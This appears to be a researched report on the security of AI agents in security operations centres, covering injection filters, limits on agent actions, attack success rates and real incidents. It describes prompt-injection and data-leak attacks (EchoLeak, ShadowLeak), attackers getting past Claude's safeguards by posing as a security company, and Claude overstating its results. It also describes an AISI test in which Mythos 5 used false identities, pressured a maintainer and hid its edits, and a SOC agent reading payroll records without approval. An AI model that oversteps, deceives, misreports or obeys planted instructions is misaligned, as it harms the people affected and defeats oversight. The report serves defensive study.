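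Filtering also takes time. The median time per check rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds on one high-end Apple computer. At that speed, a single machine would need nearly 18 hours to check 4,484 alerts, so a SOC could handle the computing load. The delay would be acceptable for an investigation that takes minutes but not for deciding whether to let an employee sign in. Koutidis and colleagues used a smaller model to pick out the entries that needed the full check. This cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

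In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the Koutidis study, put a simpler, rule-based filter in front of a similar model-based one. Fixed rules in the log-collection software shorten overlong entries and mask known attack phrases, and a language model then checks what remains. The rules caught 3 of 20 injections, and the model-based filter caught 18. One of the two it missed overrode the agent's instructions. With only 20 tests, the model-based filter's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

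The weak result for fixed rules supports David C of the NCSC's advice that developers be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them in endless ways. The rules are still worth having because they need almost no resources to run and stop attackers from overwhelming the model with huge log entries.

In Gazani and colleagues' design, the filter also raises a high-priority alert for a person each time it blocks a log entry. A blocked entry is evidence of an attack, so silently discarding it could leave analysts knowing less than they would without a filter. Alerting a person is sensible, but it adds work to a queue that the agent was supposed to shorten.

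A filter has to cover more than logs. Gazani and colleagues point out that many SOCs automatically look up suspicious addresses in shared databases of known threats. An attacker could add an entry with hidden instructions to a public database, where it would have no effect until an agent looked it up.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A filter makes an attacker less likely to take control of an agent. Limiting the agent's actions reduces the damage if the attacker succeeds, even when no filter recognises the attacker's hidden text.

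In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, the agent chooses each action from a fixed list: blocking a network address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user account, or running a script prepared in advance. The agent also supplies the target, such as an address. Ordinary software then checks the target's format and builds the command, so the agent cannot write commands itself.

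The live test used 54 simulated alerts, for which the agent proposed 41 actions. Every action needed a person's approval, and the system carried out none of them. In 36 cases, the agent correctly proposed blocking the address behind a password-guessing attack. In one, it chose the right action but the wrong target, which the format check would have rejected. In the other four, which concerned a misused account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address when it should have proposed disabling the account.

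Koutidis and colleagues count those four as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list. That is generous, since the intruder in the payroll example could sign in again from another address after the first was blocked. Blocking a legitimate address could be worse, and a format check cannot detect a wrong target. The address of a hospital's own records server is as well formed as an attacker's, so a closed list would not stop a misled agent from cutting the hospital off from its records. The list needs more rules, such as a set of machines that the agent may never block.

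A closed list also makes an agent less useful. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs favours containment, and that patching a program or undoing a bad configuration would require a longer list or a person. Each addition lets the agent do more for the defender, but also gives an attacker who controls it more to misuse.

Limiting an agent's actions does not stop an attacker who wants it to take no action, which is what an intruder in a SOC usually wants. Gazani and colleagues' design includes "none" among the approved choices, as it must when most alerts are false. The safeguard against this kind of attack is to limit the agent's power to dismiss alerts. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model should not be able to recommend inaction unless it gives explicit evidence that ordinary software can check.

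If people had to review everything the agent dismissed, hidden text could no longer keep an attack out of their sight. But this safeguard could also remove most of the time saved, because most of the gain in speed in Bono's trial came from the shorter queue.

Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts is a reasonable compromise. Suppose analysts check 5% of them and always recognise a real attack when they see one. They have a 5% chance of catching an intrusion that produces one dismissed alert, and a 92% chance if it produces 50. Sampling works well against intrusions that set off many alerts but poorly against those that set off few, so a person should probably review all of the most serious alerts.

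### How often injection succeeds against newer models

Public contests provide the most evidence on prompt injection. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a month-long contest in 2025, reports that every agent failed, with more than 2 million attempts and 60,000 policy violations overall. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that contest, includes attacks in which the user tries to mislead the agent, whereas SOC agents mostly face attacks through text that outsiders have planted.

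A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested only planted text. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that used software tools, at 4.82%, compared with 2.51% against agents that wrote code.

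Only 0.5% of attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants found at least one that worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest gave them advantages that a real attacker would often lack, including a view of the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks.

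Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a SOC uses can therefore develop attacks against the strongest one and have a good chance against the rest.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026. Newer models have done much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. However, a model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

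Developers' figures vary widely, partly because their tests allow different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of strong attacks by Gray Swan, the company that runs the contests. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for the next model, Opus 4.6, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's. The table also includes results from Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, in which AI agents searched for attacks automatically. "Safeguards" are protections outside the model, such as filters.

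| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
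| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, text hidden in content | average rate | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, automated search, no safeguards | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, automated search, no safeguards | 320 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), automated search, no safeguards | 150 | 95% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. They show that a single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. A defender gains more by finding and closing the easy routes than by slightly lowering the average success rate.

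Text planted in material that an agent reads is also much more dangerous than an attack typed into a chat. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, and roughly 75 times as often on hidden text. A vendor that advertises only the direct-attack rate is describing the wrong risk for a SOC.

Safeguards can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks, but their effect varies. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an Anthropic browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Buyers need to know how a product performs after hundreds of attempts, but VentureBeat found that developers reported such results unevenly. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google's spring report on its model gave none.

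Anthropic's more recent models seem to be improving. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test the company reported. But Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Better models on both sides

The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues is the most useful for judging whether defence is keeping up, because it paired several generations of attackers and defenders. They built 100 scenarios in which the defending model was carrying out an ordinary task with software tools. The attacking agents worked in a group of 16 and shared what they learned. They succeeded if they got the model to use a tool that had nothing to do with its task. This table shows the share of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted 150 attempts:

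| Defending model | Attacker uses the same model | Attacker uses Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 87% |

When both sides used the same model, the newest defender was far safer than the oldest, although progress was uneven. Defenders that kept an older model quickly became less safe as attackers upgraded. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attackers used the same model, but in only 34% when they used Argon. A SOC that buys an agent and leaves its model unchanged for two years may therefore find that the agent becomes easier to mislead. Comparing Argon with the Flash models probably exaggerates the trend, because the Flash models are a cheaper line.

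Gemini 4 Argon was also by far the best attacker. When the attackers used open-weight models, Argon resisted 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios. For now, that margin should protect SOCs that use the best models, but it will shrink as open-weight models improve.

Many SOCs have reasons to run an open-weight model on their own hardware, such as keeping confidential logs away from an outside company. Koutidis et al. and Gazani et al. both used locally run models in their tests. An agent built on an open-weight model is much less resistant to injection. In Kurakin et al.'s experiment, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash resisted 150 attempts by Argon in 1% to 5% of scenarios. An organisation that chooses one of these models needs stricter limits on what the agent can do.

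Kurakin and colleagues made the test hard for defenders by switching off the protections that normally surround Gemini and letting the attackers see how well each attempt had done. An intruder usually can't see what a SOC's agent concluded from a log entry, although one who obtained the same product could practise on it. The attackers also aimed for harmless actions, which gave the model no obvious reason to refuse. The situation in a SOC is similar, because marking an alert as a false alarm is an ordinary action that looks harmless.

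### The NCSC's warning and the case for limiting damage

David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and better scores don't refute this. A model that resists 99.9% of attempts still has no reliable boundary between instructions and other text, and an attacker can keep trying. David C therefore calls prompt injection a residual risk that organisations have to manage, and tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" it. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

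David C also fears a repeat of what happened with the older attack on databases. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer designs came only after a decade of break-ins. Organisations are now adding language models to their software in a similar rush.

The main reply to this warning is that defenders don't need a cure if they can limit the damage. Koutidis and colleagues argue for keeping the model at the edge of a system in which fixed rules determine what can happen. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict agents and keep untrusted text out of decisions about their actions. David C largely agrees, and advises developers to put more effort into limiting actions than into keeping hostile text out.

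The main disagreement is over how useful an agent can be under such limits. Under one strict rule, a model has only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads. According to The Record, the developer who proposed a solution of this kind acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A looser rule keeps the agent more useful but increases the risk.

Willison (2026), one of the two developers whose discussion produced that rule, thinks recent training has made injection attacks much harder, and describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an assistant failed. But Willison still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible harm, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. By this standard, an agent could be allowed to lock a payroll account, but not to delete logs or backups.

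Reversibility is a good test for agents that act, but it is harder to apply to agents that only read. Reopening a dismissed alert does not undo the theft of data that an intruder took in the meantime. The damage from a misled triage agent depends less on its permissions than on how soon someone else notices the intruder. An organisation can limit that damage by running its conventional detection rules alongside the agent, so that no single misled model can hide an entire intrusion.

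Failed attacks can also reveal an intruder. David C expects attackers to need several tries before an injection works, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against a SOC whose filter catches 94.5% of them and whose model resists 89.3% of the rest. These are the best rates from two unrelated tests, so the result is only an illustration. About six attempts would succeed, but the filter would block 945. The SOC would have a good chance of finding the attacker before an attempt succeeded if it investigated blocked attempts promptly instead of only counting them.

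## Incidents in which an organisation's own AI tools were turned or misbehaved

Tests show that hidden text can mislead a security agent, but they don't measure how often attackers try this on real organisations or how much harm it does. Incident reports are the best public evidence on both, and so far they describe few attacks on security agents. Most of the AI tools that attackers have turned against their owners were office or coding assistants, and in several cases the attackers could probably have succeeded without them.

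The incidents include both attacks with victims and demonstrations by researchers who reported the flaw to the supplier and waited for a fix. It also matters whether the tool was doing security work, whether its access made the harm possible, whether the attack would have worked without the tool, and what the victim lost.

### Hidden instructions in emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security found an attack, known as EchoLeak, that could make Copilot leak them. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee doesn't have to click on anything. When Copilot retrieves that email while working on an answer, it follows the instructions, collects other data it can reach and puts the data into a web request that the attacker can observe.

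*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls this the first real-world attack of its kind on an AI product in service. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on the product customers were using. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no case in which anyone had exploited it against a customer. Based on what an attacker could have done, Microsoft had rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's database of software flaws gave it 7.5.

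EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims. It depended entirely on the assistant, because an unopened email can't expose a company's files unless a program reads it and acts on it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024. That attack also began with an email, but the employee had to click a link before any data left the company. EchoLeak required no click, so a suspicious employee had no chance to stop the theft.

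Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The agent found sensitive messages and sent them out while browsing the web. Because the messages left from the supplier's servers, a victim's employer might have seen no trace of the theft on the employee's computer or in the browser. So a customer that has noticed no such theft can't conclude that none took place, and the supplier is better placed to know.

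Microsoft took about five months to fix the 2024 flaw, and OpenAI took about two to fix ShadowLeak, which are long waits for people whose email is at risk. But each fix protected every customer at once, because the suppliers run the software themselves. Hosted AI products therefore largely avoid installation, the slowest stage of repair.

A SOC agent that investigates suspicious emails could have all the features that EchoLeak needed. It reads text from attackers, can see sensitive records, and may look up web addresses, which gives it a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent the theft, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to do without. Amazon removed it to address a similar flaw in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links in answers.

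CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) mentions a phishing email with hidden instructions meant to confuse the AI system that sorts suspicious messages, but says such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. The tool's permissions made little difference, because the attacker only wanted it to overlook one message. The email could also have succeeded without the hidden text, so the tool was an obstacle to the attack. If the trick works, though, it may also mislead the human reviewer, since analysts in Bono's trial missed far more attacks after seeing a mistaken all-clear.

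### Coding assistants and CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

CrowdStrike's most widely quoted finding on this subject is that attackers abused AI tools at more than 90 organisations. According to its press release, the attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools and used the resulting commands to steal credentials and cryptocurrency (CrowdStrike, 2026). A reader could easily take this to mean 90 separate break-ins or 90 hijacked security agents.

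The full report describes a single campaign against software developers. In August 2025, an unidentified attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Once a developer installed one, its code looked for AI tools the developer already had, such as Claude or Gemini, and asked them to generate commands for finding passwords and cryptocurrency. None of these general coding tools was there to defend the network.

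The report's wording is also narrower than the press release's. CrowdStrike says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. It doesn't say how many had a suitable AI tool installed, or how many of the tools produced working commands. The number of CrowdStrike customers whose AI tools helped the thief could therefore be well below 90, though the total across all organisations could be higher, since most are not CrowdStrike customers.

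The attacker probably didn't need the AI tools. Malicious code was already running on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions, so it could have searched for passwords itself. In November 2025, attackers compromised 690 npm packages to spread ShaiHulud, a program that steals information and copies itself to new victims. CrowdStrike describes that attack without mentioning any use of the victims' AI tools. Concealment was probably one reason to use them, since security software can't look for a fixed list of commands if a model writes new ones each time. CrowdStrike suggests this motive for different malware that also got its commands from a model.

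In the Nx case, the intruder had already got in and used the assistant as a convenient tool, whereas in EchoLeak the assistant gave an outsider access. Restricting the assistant would have been sensible, but keeping the malicious package off the computer would have prevented the whole attack.

Thieves can also use stolen credentials to run AI services that the victim pays for. CrowdStrike left credentials in a public code repository to see what would happen, and one visitor tried to use them to run an Anthropic model in seven cloud regions.

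### Compromised parts

An agent depends on many pieces of software besides its model, and attackers have targeted those too. CrowdStrike gives the example of a connector that let AI agents use Postmark, an email service. In the third quarter of 2025, an attacker published an imitation that worked in much the same way but forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't have to trick a model, because the imitation could leak every message an agent handled even if the agent behaved correctly.

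Other attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents. The flaw let outsiders run their own code. From April 2025, several groups used it to steal credentials and install malware, and the operators of the Cerber ransomware used it to attack victims' files. Flaws of this kind long predate language models, but installing Langflow to build agents gave attackers a way in that they would not otherwise have had, so this counts as weakness that agents added.

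In 2026 such attacks reached further up the supply chain. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in March a North Korean group used a maintainer's stolen credentials to put malware into Axios, a popular JavaScript package. In June the same group planted a malicious component in at least 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents. CrowdStrike takes the second attack as a sign that components used to build AI systems are becoming targets. But Axios is not an AI package, so the group may simply target packages that many developers install.

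A compromised code scanner could be worse than a compromised Axios or Mastra, neither of which is a security product, because scanners often run on the machines that build a company's software and hold credentials for publishing it. The SolarWinds attack showed how much an intruder can gain by compromising a trusted monitoring program, and adding a language model to a scanner would not remove that risk.

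CrowdStrike is more cautious in the same report's outlook than in its press release. It says that adversaries "may seek to compromise trusted AI agents", which would make those agents malicious insiders. CrowdStrike sells protection against this threat and sees into many networks, yet in February 2026 it was still describing the threat as something that might happen.

### The Binance theft

Eight months later, an internal AI tool played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence of events from the company's incident report:

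- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets found a developer tool through a search engine and installed it. Attackers had tampered with it. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.
- **September:** A fake recruiter contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
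- **20 October:** The attackers used this second computer, together with an internal AI tool, to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and then they moved on to bitcoin and others.

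Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements: a poisoned developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Segal has a commercial interest in how companies respond to fake interviews, because Cybore makes software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls. Still, this reading fits the published timeline.

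The AI tool did help the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two more, both belonging to people who worked on the wallets. They might well have got there without it, since they had already spent more than four months on the operation, recovered from losing their first foothold and invented a company to gain a second. They would probably have tried another route, but that would have taken time and given Binance another chance to notice them.

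Neither account explains how the attackers used the tool, so it is unclear how far agents in general are to blame. The attackers may have given it misleading text, or used the second engineer's login to ask for things that the engineer could legitimately request. If they used the login, better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference, but giving the tool no more access than the person using it would have helped. It is also unclear whether the tool did any security work.

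The theft was so large that even a small share of the responsibility would be expensive. If the AI tool raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, its expected cost was $63 million. The full $6.3 billion equals the cost of 2,100 hijackings of an agent with write access, at the $3 million each used in the break-even example. An exchange holding billions in assets that thieves can move in minutes is an unusual victim, but the example shows that averages from ordinary break-ins can mislead an organisation with that much to lose.

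By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, leaving roughly $3.45 billion, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. Four minutes is too short for a person to investigate an alert, but a simple fixed limit on how much the signing service would release in an hour could have reduced the theft without a person or an AI agent.

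Segal's practical advice also has little to do with AI. Segal recommends that engineers run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards, and that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a mistake made while job hunting. Without that promise, an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to using a company laptop to interview for another job.

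### The agent that attacked a real software project

The most serious public case of an agent overstepping its task happened at AISI in July 2026 and involved no attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of those runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

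In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

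Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did not overstep in any of their 44. These rates are unreliable because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected effort.

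AISI had also created unusually permissive conditions. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed its intended scope to finish the task. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain what happened.

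AISI says that these models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, but this is less reassuring for defenders than for the public. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing without the safety filters built into the public model, Fable 5. These trusted defenders therefore use a version closer to the one AISI tested than ordinary customers do. They normally ask it to find flaws in their own code, which gives it less reason to deceive strangers, but an agent stuck on a hard problem could still look for help outside its task.

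When AISI published the report, it could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional test. The agent edited its earlier activity to hide its purpose from the people reviewing the code, but it might have done the same if it had believed the whole exercise was fictional.

AISI still treated the case as a serious incident and described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". It cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. But in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

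The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, which it already had in its other evaluations. Restricting downloads to a short list of permitted sites would have stopped most of this without anyone having to judge the model's motives.

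AISI compared its case with a similar one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July and three that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, all involving security tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* also points to coverage of OpenAI models attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These were tests of offensive skill, so they are better evidence of what capable agents can do when given a difficult goal than of how agents behave when sorting ordinary alerts.

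The one account of overstepping inside a working SOC is much milder. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes a large financial company whose agent searched personnel and payroll records while investigating a phishing email, to gather the "full employee context". Nobody had approved its use of those records, and an audit later discovered the searches. Patel doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, but it is believable. The agent had a vague instruction and broad access, and any investigator might think a clerk's job and working hours relevant to a strange login. Least-privilege access controls would have prevented the searches by keeping the agent out of records it wasn't approved to use.

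### What a list of incidents leaves out

The table compares the main cases. "Possible without it?" means whether the attacker could have done similar harm if the victim had not had the AI tool.

| Case | Attack or demonstration? | Security work? | Did the tool's access matter? | Possible without it? | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | No | Yes | No | None |
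| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | No | Yes | No | None |
| Hidden text aimed at email sorting | Attack | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
| Malicious Nx packages, 2025 | Attack | No | Slightly | Probably | Amount unknown |
| Imitation Postmark connector, 2025 | Attack | No | Yes | Probably, with another add-on | Emails, number unknown |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Attack | Unclear | Yes, for one step | Probably, with more time | $6.3bn, of which about $2.85bn frozen or intercepted |
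| AISI test, 2026 | Overstepping, no attacker | No, simulated attack | Yes | Does not apply | None found |
| SOC agent and payroll records | Overstepping, no attacker | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | None reported |

The AI tool was essential to the attack only in demonstrations. In real attacks, it was mostly one of several things that made the attacker's work easier. That could mean that criminals have easier methods and see no reason to change, or that researchers are ahead of them for now, as they were for years with attacks on databases.

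Publicity also distorts the list, because researchers gain by publishing flaws they find in famous products, whereas victims usually gain by saying as little as possible. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool. A much fuller report disclosed the tool's role four days later. Binance's loss was too large to hide, but a company that had lost $50,000 might never have written the second report. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the exchange has since hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security. They could clarify how much the tool contributed if Binance lets them publish.

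Some victims may not know that an agent was involved. Patel points out that many organisations don't record whether an AI system suggested a step, a person ordered it or the software acted alone. An investigator reading such logs would see that an account had been disabled or an alert closed, but couldn't tell that hidden text had prompted it.

Incident reports also leave out the agents that ran without trouble, so they can't show how often agents fail. Ten hijackings in a year would be far more worrying among 1,000 organisations than among 100,000. AISI's test is unusual in giving the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated from it, but that rate applies only to the conditions AISI chose.

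The shortage of SOC cases suggests either that attackers succeed less often than the break-even example assumes or that victims overlook most successful attacks. In that example, 1,000 organisations with read-only agents would together suffer 200 hijackings a year. If only one in 20 became public, there would be ten reports a year, but the best-documented incidents include no confirmed hijacking of a SOC agent. Victims could well overlook attacks on triage agents, because a successful one leaves only a closed alert marked as a false alarm.

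## How state-backed groups use AI agents

Investigators have reported few cases of attackers turning a security agent against its owner, but many of attackers running their own agents. The attackers running their own agents include state-backed groups, and some of the software these groups use began as a tool for defenders. In November 2025, the main public evidence that state-backed groups were using agents was one company's disputed report. A year later, the evidence included warnings from the FBI, CISA, the NCSC, Microsoft and Google.

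### Anthropic's 2025 report and the doubts about it

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts involved. It estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to decide whether to move from surveying a target to breaking in.

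The attackers had built software that split an intrusion into small tasks and passed them to Claude. Most of the other programs they used were ordinary open-source testing tools. To get past Claude's safeguards, they told it that it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test.

Several outside researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. It gave little public evidence for the link to the Chinese state. It also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful, and it urged defenders to use such models. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because the few decisions people made may have mattered more than the many steps they left to Claude.

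Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its findings, as defenders have to check an agent's verdicts.

Anthropic was well placed to see how the group used Claude, because the requests passed through its own systems, but it was less able to tell who employed the group. Other companies have since described a similar division of labour between people and agents, which makes Anthropic's account of how the group used Claude more believable.

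Google's view shifted over the following year. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a warning published on 30 October, reports that in September the company had seen only the more advanced attackers starting to move from simple prompts to agents. By 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its subtitle that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Most of the reports in between concern one tool.

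### What ARTEX automates

ARTEX, a penetration-testing tool, is the best-known example of what CISA calls an agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. A Chinese engineer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to most accounts, though *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August.

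ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and software like ARTEX to the chassis and wheels. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and a team of agents then works through the usual stages of an intrusion: surveying what the target exposes to the internet, trying known weaknesses and passwords, gaining wider access and collecting data.

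Testers have long had separate programs for each of these stages. The framework mostly replaces the person who reads one program's results, decides what to try next and starts another program. Few people can do that well, and each can follow only a few leads at once.

AI agents could change which organisations get an attacker's full attention. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems. Roth argues that skilled intruders used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automated scanning, but agents are cheap enough to search a small organisation's custom software, old services and forgotten web pages as well. This fits the FBI's description of ARTEX as good at finding systems that get less security attention, such as supplier portals and old services. A town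 council with incomplete records of its own servers would then lose any protection it had from being a low-value target.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

The best-documented case of a state-backed group using AI agents comes from Microsoft, which describes attacks by Storm-0940, a group that it links to China and that mainly steals data. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had been using ARTEX agents since September against hundreds of organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other sectors. Most of the targeting failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access to many organisations' cloud systems. In several cases, it gained privileged access less than three hours after the initial targeting.

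One victim was ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, including to firms that run other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service protects data that customers keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers had given it standing permission to enter their systems. The attackers stole the service's credentials and tried to enter customers' systems by posing as the service.

According to *Microsoft*, an Infosecurity Magazine article (Coker, 2026), the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud), making 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft found signs of further activity in multiple customers' systems, including changes that would let the intruders return.

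ConnectWise identified suspicious activity on 15 October and found the unauthorised access two days later. It then took several services offline, including the backup service, which customers had bought to help them recover from trouble. It found no sign that the intruders had compromised the stored backups, but customers went without the service for days before ConnectWise began restoring it on 22 October.

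Much of the password guessing was conspicuous. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed log-ons on 11 October alone, four days before ConnectWise raised the alarm, although it is unclear how many of them ConnectWise could see. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response, which a system returns when it has blocked an account after too many failures. Account lockout is an old fixed rule that doesn't use AI.

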